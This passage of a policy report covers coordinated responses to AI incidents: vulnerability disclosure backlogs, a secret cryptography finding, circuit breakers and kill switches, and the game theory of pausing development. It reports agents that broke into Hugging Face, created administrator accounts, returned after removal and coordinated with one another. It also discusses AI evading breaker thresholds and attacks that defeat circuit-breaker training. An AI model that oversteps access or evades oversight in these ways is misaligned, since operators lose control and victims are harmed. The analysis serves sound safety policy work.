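Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its total, but the number marked fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck suggests that there are many duplicates because reports waited so long that somebody else found and fixed the same flaws first.

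VulnCheck's count of 217 is probably too low. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. Of the 5,087 flaws reported in 680 projects, 629 is about 12% and 217 is about 4%. Neither figure includes flaws that partners fixed in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. On either count, maintainers had yet to patch most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

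Human review is the bottleneck both in reporting flaws and in handling the reports. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand (Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)). It began to let maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which gets reports out faster but gives maintainers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had nine left to assess. Since late October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, without an embargo.

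Wrong severity ratings make the queue of reports harder to manage. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's new policy gives serious flaws the 30-day deadline, so inflated ratings would put nearly every flaw on that deadline. A plan for joint patching should therefore include paid help for maintainers and a limit on how many reports each project receives at once. Anthropic already agrees on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch of reports.

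### Why financial regulators worry about speed

Banks depend on software they did not write and cannot repair. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that the financial sector, its technology suppliers, and the energy and telecoms networks it relies on must all patch quickly. She cited estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If those estimates are right, defenders with early access to a closed model have about that long before attackers can run a comparable model without restrictions.

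Patching currently takes up much of that time. The rating agency Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had called for "collective action" and warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

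Patching quickly is also risky. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Breeden cited it as an example of how patching can disrupt banks. If every bank installs the same patch on the same night, a mistake in it could stop them all. Engineers normally guard against this by updating a few machines first and waiting, but attackers can study the patch in the meantime. Regulators could ask the largest banks to test urgent patches together before release, so the general rollout can be fast.

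Breeden also wants authorities to expect disruption at several firms at once. She asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022, or whether key firms should be able to rebuild their main systems from bare machines. Either ability would make quick patching less risky, because a bank could survive a faulty patch.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

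Two rival AI companies came close to a synchronised response at the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, during tests of models they had not yet released, that part of the internet's cryptography has mathematical weaknesses. The companies described what they had done in a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). The events became public in stages:

- 2 December: three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, in *Feds*, 2026). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported faster migration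 in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC, backed the US advice too.
- 3 December: the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
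- 5 December: Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were the source.

Their actions cover several of the steps in a synchronised response, but the first two are missing.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prohibition and trigger | No published red line or threshold started the response |
| Notification | Both companies told the US government, which told Britain |
| Decision | The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when |
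| Technical action | They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and began strengthening safeguards against new attacks on cryptography |
| Migration | Both moved their own switch to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of 2027 |
| Check | They announced no outside check of these measures |

Anthropic's published thresholds don't cover cyberattacks, and neither company mentioned OpenAI's Critical threshold. Both companies justified their tests and early warning by citing the practice in cryptography, where researchers try to break a system so that defenders have time to replace it. The case is encouraging because rivals took the same steps within a short time. It is weaker evidence that they would jointly stop selling a model, since neither had to withdraw a product or give up customers.

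Both kinds of patch were needed, but one was far faster to deploy. The companies can add safeguards to their hosted models within days or weeks. The weaknesses in the cryptography lie in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the method wherever they use it. The NSA's advice, as summarised in ISSSource's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), starts with an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography. Operators then replace or reconfigure certificates (the files that prove a website's identity), update software, sort through the systems they cannot upgrade and monitor for any weak cryptography that remains. Some laptops, routers and door-badge readers have cryptography that was set at the factory and cannot be changed, so their owners will have to buy new ones.

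Progress on post-quantum cryptography is uneven. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement without doing anything. But the security company Artemis reported that 95% of the certificates it sees among its customers still use RSA-2048, an older method, and none are post-quantum. Both figures can be true because a connection can use post-quantum encryption for its traffic while still relying on an RSA certificate to verify the server's identity.

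The official deadlines are also later than the two companies' own. Britain kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and a US order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Migration comes too late for some data. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted files to read once they can decrypt them.

### Secrecy and openness

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. Withholding these details protects users from attackers who could not have found the weaknesses alone. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. There is usually no replacement ready when a flaw is discovered, but the post-quantum standards already existed and rest on different mathematics, so the companies could offer a remedy without explaining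 the danger.

The secrecy caused problems within days. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes a "messy and confusing" disclosure that left people without enough information and making alarming guesses, including that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been briefed but could not share all the details. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of cryptographic methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He may be wrong, but skilled attackers can draw the same conclusion from the same advice, so partial secrecy can give them a hint about where to look while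 leaving the public confused.

Outsiders also can't check a secret result. Anthropic could openly publish weaknesses in two other cryptographic methods in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because they affected no system in use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains how such results can be verified. If a complete attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. A subtler result may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that the proof is about the right question. In December the public could rely only on statements from the companies and two governments, one of which had learned of the discovery from the other.

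A few days earlier, Anthropic had taken a middle course with separate research on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, showing the results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government before publishing them. A synchronised response could use a standing group of this kind, with members from several countries, to confirm a secret finding and announce how urgent it is. The group would have to be small to limit the risk of a leak.

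Unlike ordinary disclosure, the joint statement sets no end date for secrecy, which makes the secrecy harder to defend. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, so the chance that someone else finds the weaknesses will grow while the world migrates. The companies could agree with the reviewers to publish the methods once the most important systems have moved, or sooner if there are signs that an attacker already has the methods.

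## Circuit breakers that act automatically

Patching a faulty system takes hours at best and often weeks, so somebody may have to stop it before the patch is ready. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as saying that people would have to decide when to pull the lever, possibly before they had all the information. The designers of a circuit breaker make that decision in advance, at a calmer time, by choosing the condition that triggers it.

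People use the name for three different mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Input | Condition | Action | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inside a model | The model's internal state as it writes | The state begins to resemble those behind harmful answers | The answer turns into a refusal or nonsense | None needed |
| Automatic stop on an agent | Steps, spending, repeated actions or security alerts | A preset limit | The agent, or every agent of its kind, pauses or stops | A person reviews the case and restarts it |
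| Sector-wide halt | One measure of danger across many companies | An agreed level | Every participating company pauses the same kind of service | Automatic after a short, fixed time |

Only a sector-wide halt would stop several companies at once. The AI industry does not have one, but stock exchanges do.

### Training a model to break off

The Chatham House paper uses "circuit breakers" to mean the training method, or something close to it. It defines them as mechanisms that "trip" when a model's output meets certain conditions, through a "rerouting process" meant to make the model intrinsically safe. Its term for a more immediate shutdown or pause is "kill switch".

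Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They observed that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse, and that the harmful ability remains intact for a user who gets past the refusal. They retrained two small open-weight models to move their internal states away from those that had originally produced harmful answers, while keeping their internal states during ordinary conversations as close as possible to the original. Afterwards, the models tended to become incoherent when they began a harmful answer.

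The researchers then made harmful requests under ten conditions, nine of which included an attempt to bypass the safeguards. On average, one model's compliance rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% and the other's from 38.1% to 3.8%. Their scores on a ten-point conversation test barely changed (7.60 to 7.53 and 8.05 to 8.00). An older defence, which trains a model against known attacks, left the first model complying 31.7% of the time and cut its conversation score to 6.00.

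A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the retrained models, using attacks that require direct access to a model's inner workings. Zou and colleagues had included a version of this test and called it unrealistically strong, and Schwinn accepted that the result might not carry over to ordinary use. The result matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has that access. Both papers tested small models that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models.

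A circuit breaker that interrupts a model's answer would do little to help coordinate a response to a crossed red line, even if it worked perfectly. It stops one answer in one conversation, and nobody else learns of it unless the developer records the event and tells others.

### Automatic stops on agents

An agent can do damage through a long series of steps that each look harmless, so engineers also put limits on the agent as a whole. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, a practitioner's guide with working code, tries four:

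- a hard stop, which combines a switch outside the agent with a cap on its number of steps;
- a spending ceiling;
- a pause that lasts until a person approves the next step;
- a pattern breaker, which stops an agent that keeps repeating itself.

Caps on steps and spending are easy to check and don't require anyone to judge what the agent is trying to do. They won't stop an agent that causes harm quickly and cheaply. There is some evidence that they would have helped in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI found that agents it allowed to work for longer were more likely to probe their test environment and join the improvised message board.

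OpenAI's 30-minute rule is only partly automatic, because software raises the alarm but staff have to pause the work. OpenAI is building a system that would end a test if nobody answered the alarm, and another that could halt all tests or all agents of a given type across the company. A sector-wide pause would need something like the second system at each developer.

Designers also have to choose what happens if the breaker fails. Hemingway recommends that the agent stop, and Gruetzemacher wants disconnection to be the default for breakers of every size. Nitzberg goes furthest, suggesting to Hall that each data-centre chip should need a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. Stopping by default makes sense for a hazardous test, where a needless stop wastes a few hours of research. But if chips all over the world depended on one signal, a fault in the transmitter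 could cut off hospitals and banks within a minute.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, was still in committee in mid-September. According to Hall, it would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. An automatic circuit breaker needs that ability and a condition that triggers it.

### How US stock exchanges halt together

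Every US stock exchange stops trading when share prices fall far enough in a day. The trigger is a drop in the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Action |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | All trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | All trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m.

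Regulators needed several attempts to find these numbers. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the history in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the current rules permanent. Exchanges adopted the first version in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and set the trigger at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but on 27 October 1997 that was again only about 4.5%, and trading stopped on a day when the industry saw no need for it. They switched to percentages in 1998, starting at 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices fell 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt. The present levels date from 2012.

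The index first reached one of these thresholds in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it fell by 7% on four days. The times in the table come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with industry advisers.

| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
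| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the breaker worked. Each time, exchange staff opened a shared call before the halt and kept it open until all trading had resumed. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly, and all of them were trading again within 30 minutes of the end of the halt. About 5,000 options trades were executed after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them.

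It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they had, because prices swung less afterwards. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, so there was almost no earlier trading that day to compare with, and prices usually swing less after the first few minutes anyway. The SEC was satisfied that the halts had done no apparent harm.

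### China's four days

China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016 and set the levels much lower. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index hit both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January. The market lost more than a tenth of its value in four trading days, and the authorities suspended the breaker on 8 January.

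One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before it arrives, and so bring it on. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which prices swing more widely and trading surges as the market nears the threshold, making a halt more likely. The researchers' market data fit these predictions. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) found that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the point at which prices reflected the news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small sample of Chinese stocks that also had individual price limits. By one measure, the pull of those limits grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Other researchers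 found no magnet effect in the Chinese data.

In the US, by contrast, the MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, but the evidence is weak. After each halt, the index fell further but settled before reaching 13%, whereas a magnet effect should have pulled it to that threshold. However, the index fell by at least 6% on only five days in that period, and on four of them it went on to reach 7%. Those further falls could be due to a magnet effect or simply to the pandemic. A magnet effect cannot have contributed much on 16 March, because trading stopped one second after the market opened.

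The spacing of the levels probably matters. After the 5% halt, a Chinese trader knew that a further two-point fall would close the market until the next day, which was a good reason to sell immediately. After the first American halt, the market had to fall another six points to trigger the next one, which would also last only 15 minutes. Hui Chen also asked, in an interview with MIT Sloan, whether the US market had needed so many pauses during "a major fundamental shock". A halt gives traders time to think, but they may still want to sell if the cause is a shock such as a pandemic.

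### What carries over to AI

The short halt carries over best to AI. It disrupts companies little enough that they can accept an occasional false alarm, and because everyone knows when it will end, nobody has to negotiate the restart. The exchanges' habits also carry over. Exchanges rehearse halts several times a year, and they must now send the SEC an analysis within six months of any real one.

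A single operator would be harder to arrange, but possible. The United States has many stock exchanges, but one company calculates the index for all of them, and common rules require every exchange to stop trading, without a vote, when it falls by a set amount. AI companies could similarly have a clearing house count incidents. The clearing house would need a backup, as the MWCB Working Group recommended for the S&P 500.

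AI has no agreed equivalent of the stock index that triggers a trading halt. Share prices are public and change by the second, and traders produce them by risking their own money. Information about AI incidents is mostly private, arrives late and comes from companies that would rather not give it. Developers also differ in what they count.

An AI halt is weaker than a market halt in two other ways. Exchanges control where trading happens, so closing them stops the selling, but pausing hosted agents has no effect on stolen or open-weight copies running elsewhere. Exchanges could also cancel the trades that still went through in March 2020, while a developer cannot undo what an agent did to somebody's files in the minute after the pause began.

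### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher reserves quick-reset breakers mainly for accidents, in which AI systems trigger one another much as trading programs can in a flash crash. A breaker can separate the systems before anyone knows which is at fault. It is also politically easy to adopt, because power grids and nuclear reactors already have similar devices.

An AI system that works against its operators would adapt. It might learn the breaker's threshold and stay below it, or wait out the pause and carry on. A quick automatic restart is the worst design against such a system, so Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation. He makes an exception for extreme cases in which people can no longer respond at all, where a breaker with a very high threshold might be the last resort.

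The argument is sound, but it requires responders to know which kind of failure they are facing, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart during detection. The Hugging Face break-in shows how long that can take. When Hugging Face published its first notice, it could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Criminals might have been using the agents as a tool, which would fit neither of Gruetzemacher's categories. Hugging Face learned four days later that the agents were OpenAI's.

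The type of incident was still debatable after that. The agents had set out to beat a badly designed test, and much of the trouble arose because they found one another, which sounds like an accident. But they also created administrator accounts for themselves and came back after OpenAI had shut them out. Gruetzemacher calls cases like this "emergent autonomous dynamics", in which complex systems act as though hostile without any strategic intent. He classes them as accidents, so they would get the breaker and the quick reset. OpenAI did more or less that in early July, and the agents were back on the internet soon after the restart.

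If staff had treated the case as hostile from the start, they would have spent time seeking approval while the agents were still moving. The sensible rule for an unclear case is to stop the systems automatically, as if it were an accident, but restart them only after a person has seen evidence that it was one. Some harmless faults would then keep systems offline for longer than necessary. One company can easily tolerate that during a test, but it would be expensive across a whole industry, so the longer hold should apply only to the products under suspicion.

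### A breaker for unattended agents

Suppose the main developers and cloud providers agreed to pause one class of product together: hosted agents that run without supervision and have open access to the internet. The breaker could work as follows:

1. Input: developers, cloud providers and victims report every case in which an agent enters a system it has no permission to use. A clearing house, staffed day and night, counts a case once the victim's records match those of the developer or cloud provider.
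2. Condition: the clearing house verifies at least 12 cases in a day. They must involve agents from at least three developers, with no developer responsible for more than half.
3. Action: every participating developer stops launching such agents and freezes those already running for two hours. Agents whose every step a person approves carry on, as do those of registered security teams.
4. Reset: service resumes automatically after two hours. The exception is any product whose agents ignored the pause or returned to a system after their removal, which stays off until an official decides otherwise.

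The condition about several developers keeps one company's fault from stopping everybody. The exception in the reset hands a possible adversary over to people.

To see why the threshold is 12, suppose there are normally four unrelated cases a day, arriving at random, and that a serious shared fault would raise the number to 20. The table ignores the rule about several developers. Applying that rule would make all of these trips somewhat rarer.

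| Cases a day needed to trip | Mistaken trips, with 4 normal cases a day | Mistaken trips, with 8 normal cases a day | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 a year | 103 a year | 99.5% |
| 12 | 1 every 3 years | 41 a year | 98% |
| 15 | 1 every 140 years | 6 a year | 90% |

The middle columns show that a fixed limit becomes too sensitive as use grows, as happened with the Dow Jones trigger. If people used twice as many agents and nothing else changed, a well-chosen limit of 12 would go from causing one mistaken pause every three years to causing one every nine days. The clearing house should therefore count cases per million hours of agent use, just as the exchanges moved from points to percentages.

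Real cases would also be correlated. If several companies bought the same detection software and an update made it flag harmless traffic, a dozen false reports could arrive within an hour. Matching records would catch some of these. A stricter rule could require reports from at least two different detection systems, but it would miss more real faults, as a second capability test would.

Developers could also cheat, most obviously by not reporting cases. When the count stands at 11, a developer knows that reporting one more would switch off its own product, and it may delay on the grounds that the evidence needs more work. Reports from victims and cloud providers reduce the developer's control over the count, and a penalty for late reporting would discourage delay. A developer could also pass its agents off as supervised by having an employee click "approve" all day, so the agreement would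 have to define supervision by what the person checks.

A criminal or a hostile government might trip the breaker deliberately, to embarrass the industry or to switch off the agents defending a target shortly before attacking it. Inventing 12 cases would be difficult if each needs matching records from two organisations, but causing 12 small, genuine intrusions might not be. Security teams are exempt so that their defensive agents can keep running, but the exemption also shows attackers which accounts are worth stealing.

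A public counter could create its own magnet effect. Customers who saw it reach ten might rush to start long jobs before the pause, adding to the load at the worst moment. The clearing house could publish the rule but release the daily count only afterwards. It should also keep the live count off any system that agents can reach.

Verification is the weakest part of an automatic circuit breaker for AI. A stock index updates within seconds, but matching two companies' records might take hours, or days, as it did in the Hugging Face case. In the meantime, unverified reports could trigger a milder response, such as a limit on new agents.

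This breaker would not have tripped in July 2026, because the agents all came from one developer. OpenAI's own stop rules are the right tool for a case like that. A sector-wide pause would suit a fault that many companies share, such as a corrupted software tool that all their agents use. Each company would see two or three odd cases, and only the clearing house would see all of them. Nobody has yet published a count of such cases, so the companies would have to collect reports for some months before they could set a limit.

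## Why it is hard to stop together

Each developer would lose little from a two-hour pause in unattended agents, but far more from a halt of weeks or months. A company that ignores a long halt can take its rivals' customers and get ahead in research while they are stopped. A developer that would gladly stop if everyone else did may therefore refuse to stop first.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each have to decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stop work on a dangerous kind of model. The invented scores in the table show how good each outcome is for one developer, counting both profit and safety.

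| One developer's choice | The other stops | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, if a lead is worth little | 2 | 1 |
| Continue, if a lead is worth a lot | 4 | 1 |

Each developer gets a payoff of 3 if both stop and 1 if both continue. Whether both stop depends on how much a developer gains by continuing alone.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to stop, and a developer's payoff is 3 if both stop, 2 if it continues while the other stops, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it stops alone. Each developer then wants to do whatever the other does. If the chance that the other stops is *p*, stopping is worth 3*p* on average, and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is therefore the better choice when the other developer is more than 50% likely to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because the players need only enough confidence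 in each other to stop together.

The more developers there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that all the others will stop. Suppose a developer benefits from stopping only if all five of its rivals stop too, and each rival independently has an 85% chance of doing so. The chance that all five stop is only 44% (0.85⁵), so the developer should continue even though it trusts each rival individually.

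If continuing alone is worth 4, trusting the other side to stop does not help. Continuing is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than stopping, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A pact can hold only if the chance of detection times the penalty for cheating is more than 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, the penalty must be more than 4, the whole payoff from continuing alone. If they catch 80%, a penalty above 1.25 is enough.

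Inspectors also make mistakes, and the risk of being wrongly punished makes honesty less attractive. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the rates at which violators and honest developers are punished. If inspectors catch 80% of violators but wrongly punish 20% of honest developers, the penalty has to exceed about 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6).

It is unclear whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view in its headline. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking developers to pause large training runs for six months, and that no developer did because none could be confident the others would follow. His explanation fits an assurance game, but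 the developers would also have declined to pause in a prisoner's dilemma.

In June 2026, Anthropic made an offer that is also consistent with both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. Its Anthropic Institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma could say it too, since it wouldn't have to slow down until the others did.

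The essay *An easy coordination problem* argues that four of the people who run the leading companies, all of whom say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, could surely agree on a mutual pause and work out how to police it if they wanted to. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the race is inevitable. The argument is strongest if the four are in an assurance game, where a few conversations could be enough to secure a pause. But they also answer to investors, and other developers could take advantage of a pause.

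The value of a lead probably depends on what the companies agree to stop. Nobody gains a lasting advantage from running customer-service agents for two extra hours, so a short halt of one product looks like an assurance game. A company that expects AI to build its own successors may think a few months' lead would be decisive. A halt to automated research is therefore more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma and to need inspectors and penalties.

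### Policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written safety policies that let them weaken their safeguards if a rival goes ahead without similar ones. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause that applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the rival.

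There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because a company that can resume quickly loses less by stopping first. Suppose a developer notices within weeks that its rival has carried on, and starts again. Stopping alone might then be worth 0.5 instead of 0, while the rival's shorter lead might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. Stopping is now worthwhile if the other developer is more than 50% likely to stop, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. This change depends on the developer noticing quickly that its rival has continued.

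The least careful company could end up setting the standard for everyone. One reckless release, or even a false rumour of one, could lead several companies to relax their safeguards. Mengesha regards Anthropic's clause as the right kind of mechanism, conditional and transparent, but thinks it works in the wrong direction because it loosens a commitment without adding anything to the response. Anthropic's June offer would instead make the company stricter if its rivals became stricter.

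### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The two-developer game assumes that everyone knows what happens if both continue, but nobody knows how capable a model can become before it is too dangerous to control. *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, examines a similar problem in climate policy.

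In one experiment, volunteers played in groups for real money. Each player decided how much to pay into a common pool, and if the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group suffered a large loss. The researchers varied how precisely players knew the threshold. When players knew it exactly or almost exactly, groups often paid enough. When it could lie anywhere in a wide range, contributions fell sharply and nearly every group fell short. Mengesha cites the experiment in his argument about AI and stresses that groups fell short even when their members understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

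An invented example shows why. Ten players will each lose €20 if the pool is too small.

| What the players know about the threshold | What one more euro does for the player who pays it |
|---|---|
| Exactly €100, and the pool stands at €99 | Prevents a certain loss of €20 |
| Somewhere between €95 and €105 | Cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth, worth €2 |
| Somewhere between €50 and €150 | Cuts the chance of disaster by a hundredth, worth €0.20 |

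In the last row, the euro is worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the player who pays it, so a selfish player keeps it. A player who pays breaks even when the range is €20 wide, gains when it is narrower, and loses when it is wider, which gives each player a reason to leave paying to the others.

A vague red line for AI weakens cooperation even among people who fear what lies beyond it, because each company can tell itself that its next model probably won't cause a disaster. Negotiators can't remove the scientific uncertainty, but they can agree on a precise test for whether the line has been crossed and guarantee a penalty for crossing it. Companies would then face a known legal threshold, though it would only approximate the real danger.

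The experiment differs from AI development in two ways. The players' contributions added up, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. If a single developer can build a dangerous model, its rivals' restraint does not compensate. On the other hand, only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and each can watch what the others release and adjust. Volunteers playing for modest sums are also weak evidence of how executives behave when billions of dollars are at stake, so the experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports any forecast.

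### What companies offered in 2026

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

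The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also committed their employers to nothing. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) calls the request vague. The statement is good evidence that many insiders believe nobody yet has the means to slow down together, but much weaker evidence about whether their companies would use those means.

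In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

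He proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed itself to only one of them.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's | Each frontier company | To do it now, alone | None, though Amodei wants governments to make other companies match it |
| Set common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Nothing alone | Coordination across the industry, and government support where the law is an obstacle |
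| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Nothing alone | Some way to verify compliance |

Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Hosting evaluators takes staff time and gives up some of Anthropic's privacy but does not reduce its lead, and each step that might reduce its lead depends on somebody else. A company would act this way if it wanted a slowdown but feared losing the race, or if it wanted only to look responsible. The evaluators would at least help rivals tell which, because they could report whether the company was keeping its promises.

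Rivals answered within days. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators with the same kind of access. Elon Musk supported the proposal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said its direction was correct but parts of it needed another look. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but objected to letting a handful of organisations control AI. None of them announced when they would slow down or by how much.

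Critics doubted the motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position benefits the leader most, and a company in fourth place might score "both stop" much lower than 3. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published just before the essay, the New York legislator Alex Bores noted that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that volunteers for scrutiny can also still choose who examines it. White also reports that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

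At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An audit could reveal that a company had gone ahead with something dangerous, but a voluntary accord carries no penalty for doing so.

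By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is less favorable to a pause than the June offer, which had included a temporary one. The two positions are compatible if he meant an open-ended stop of the whole field, in which case he might still accept a short halt tied to a particular fault.

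Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of staying ahead so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that a company that races to set an example makes its rivals race harder too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

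### Competition law

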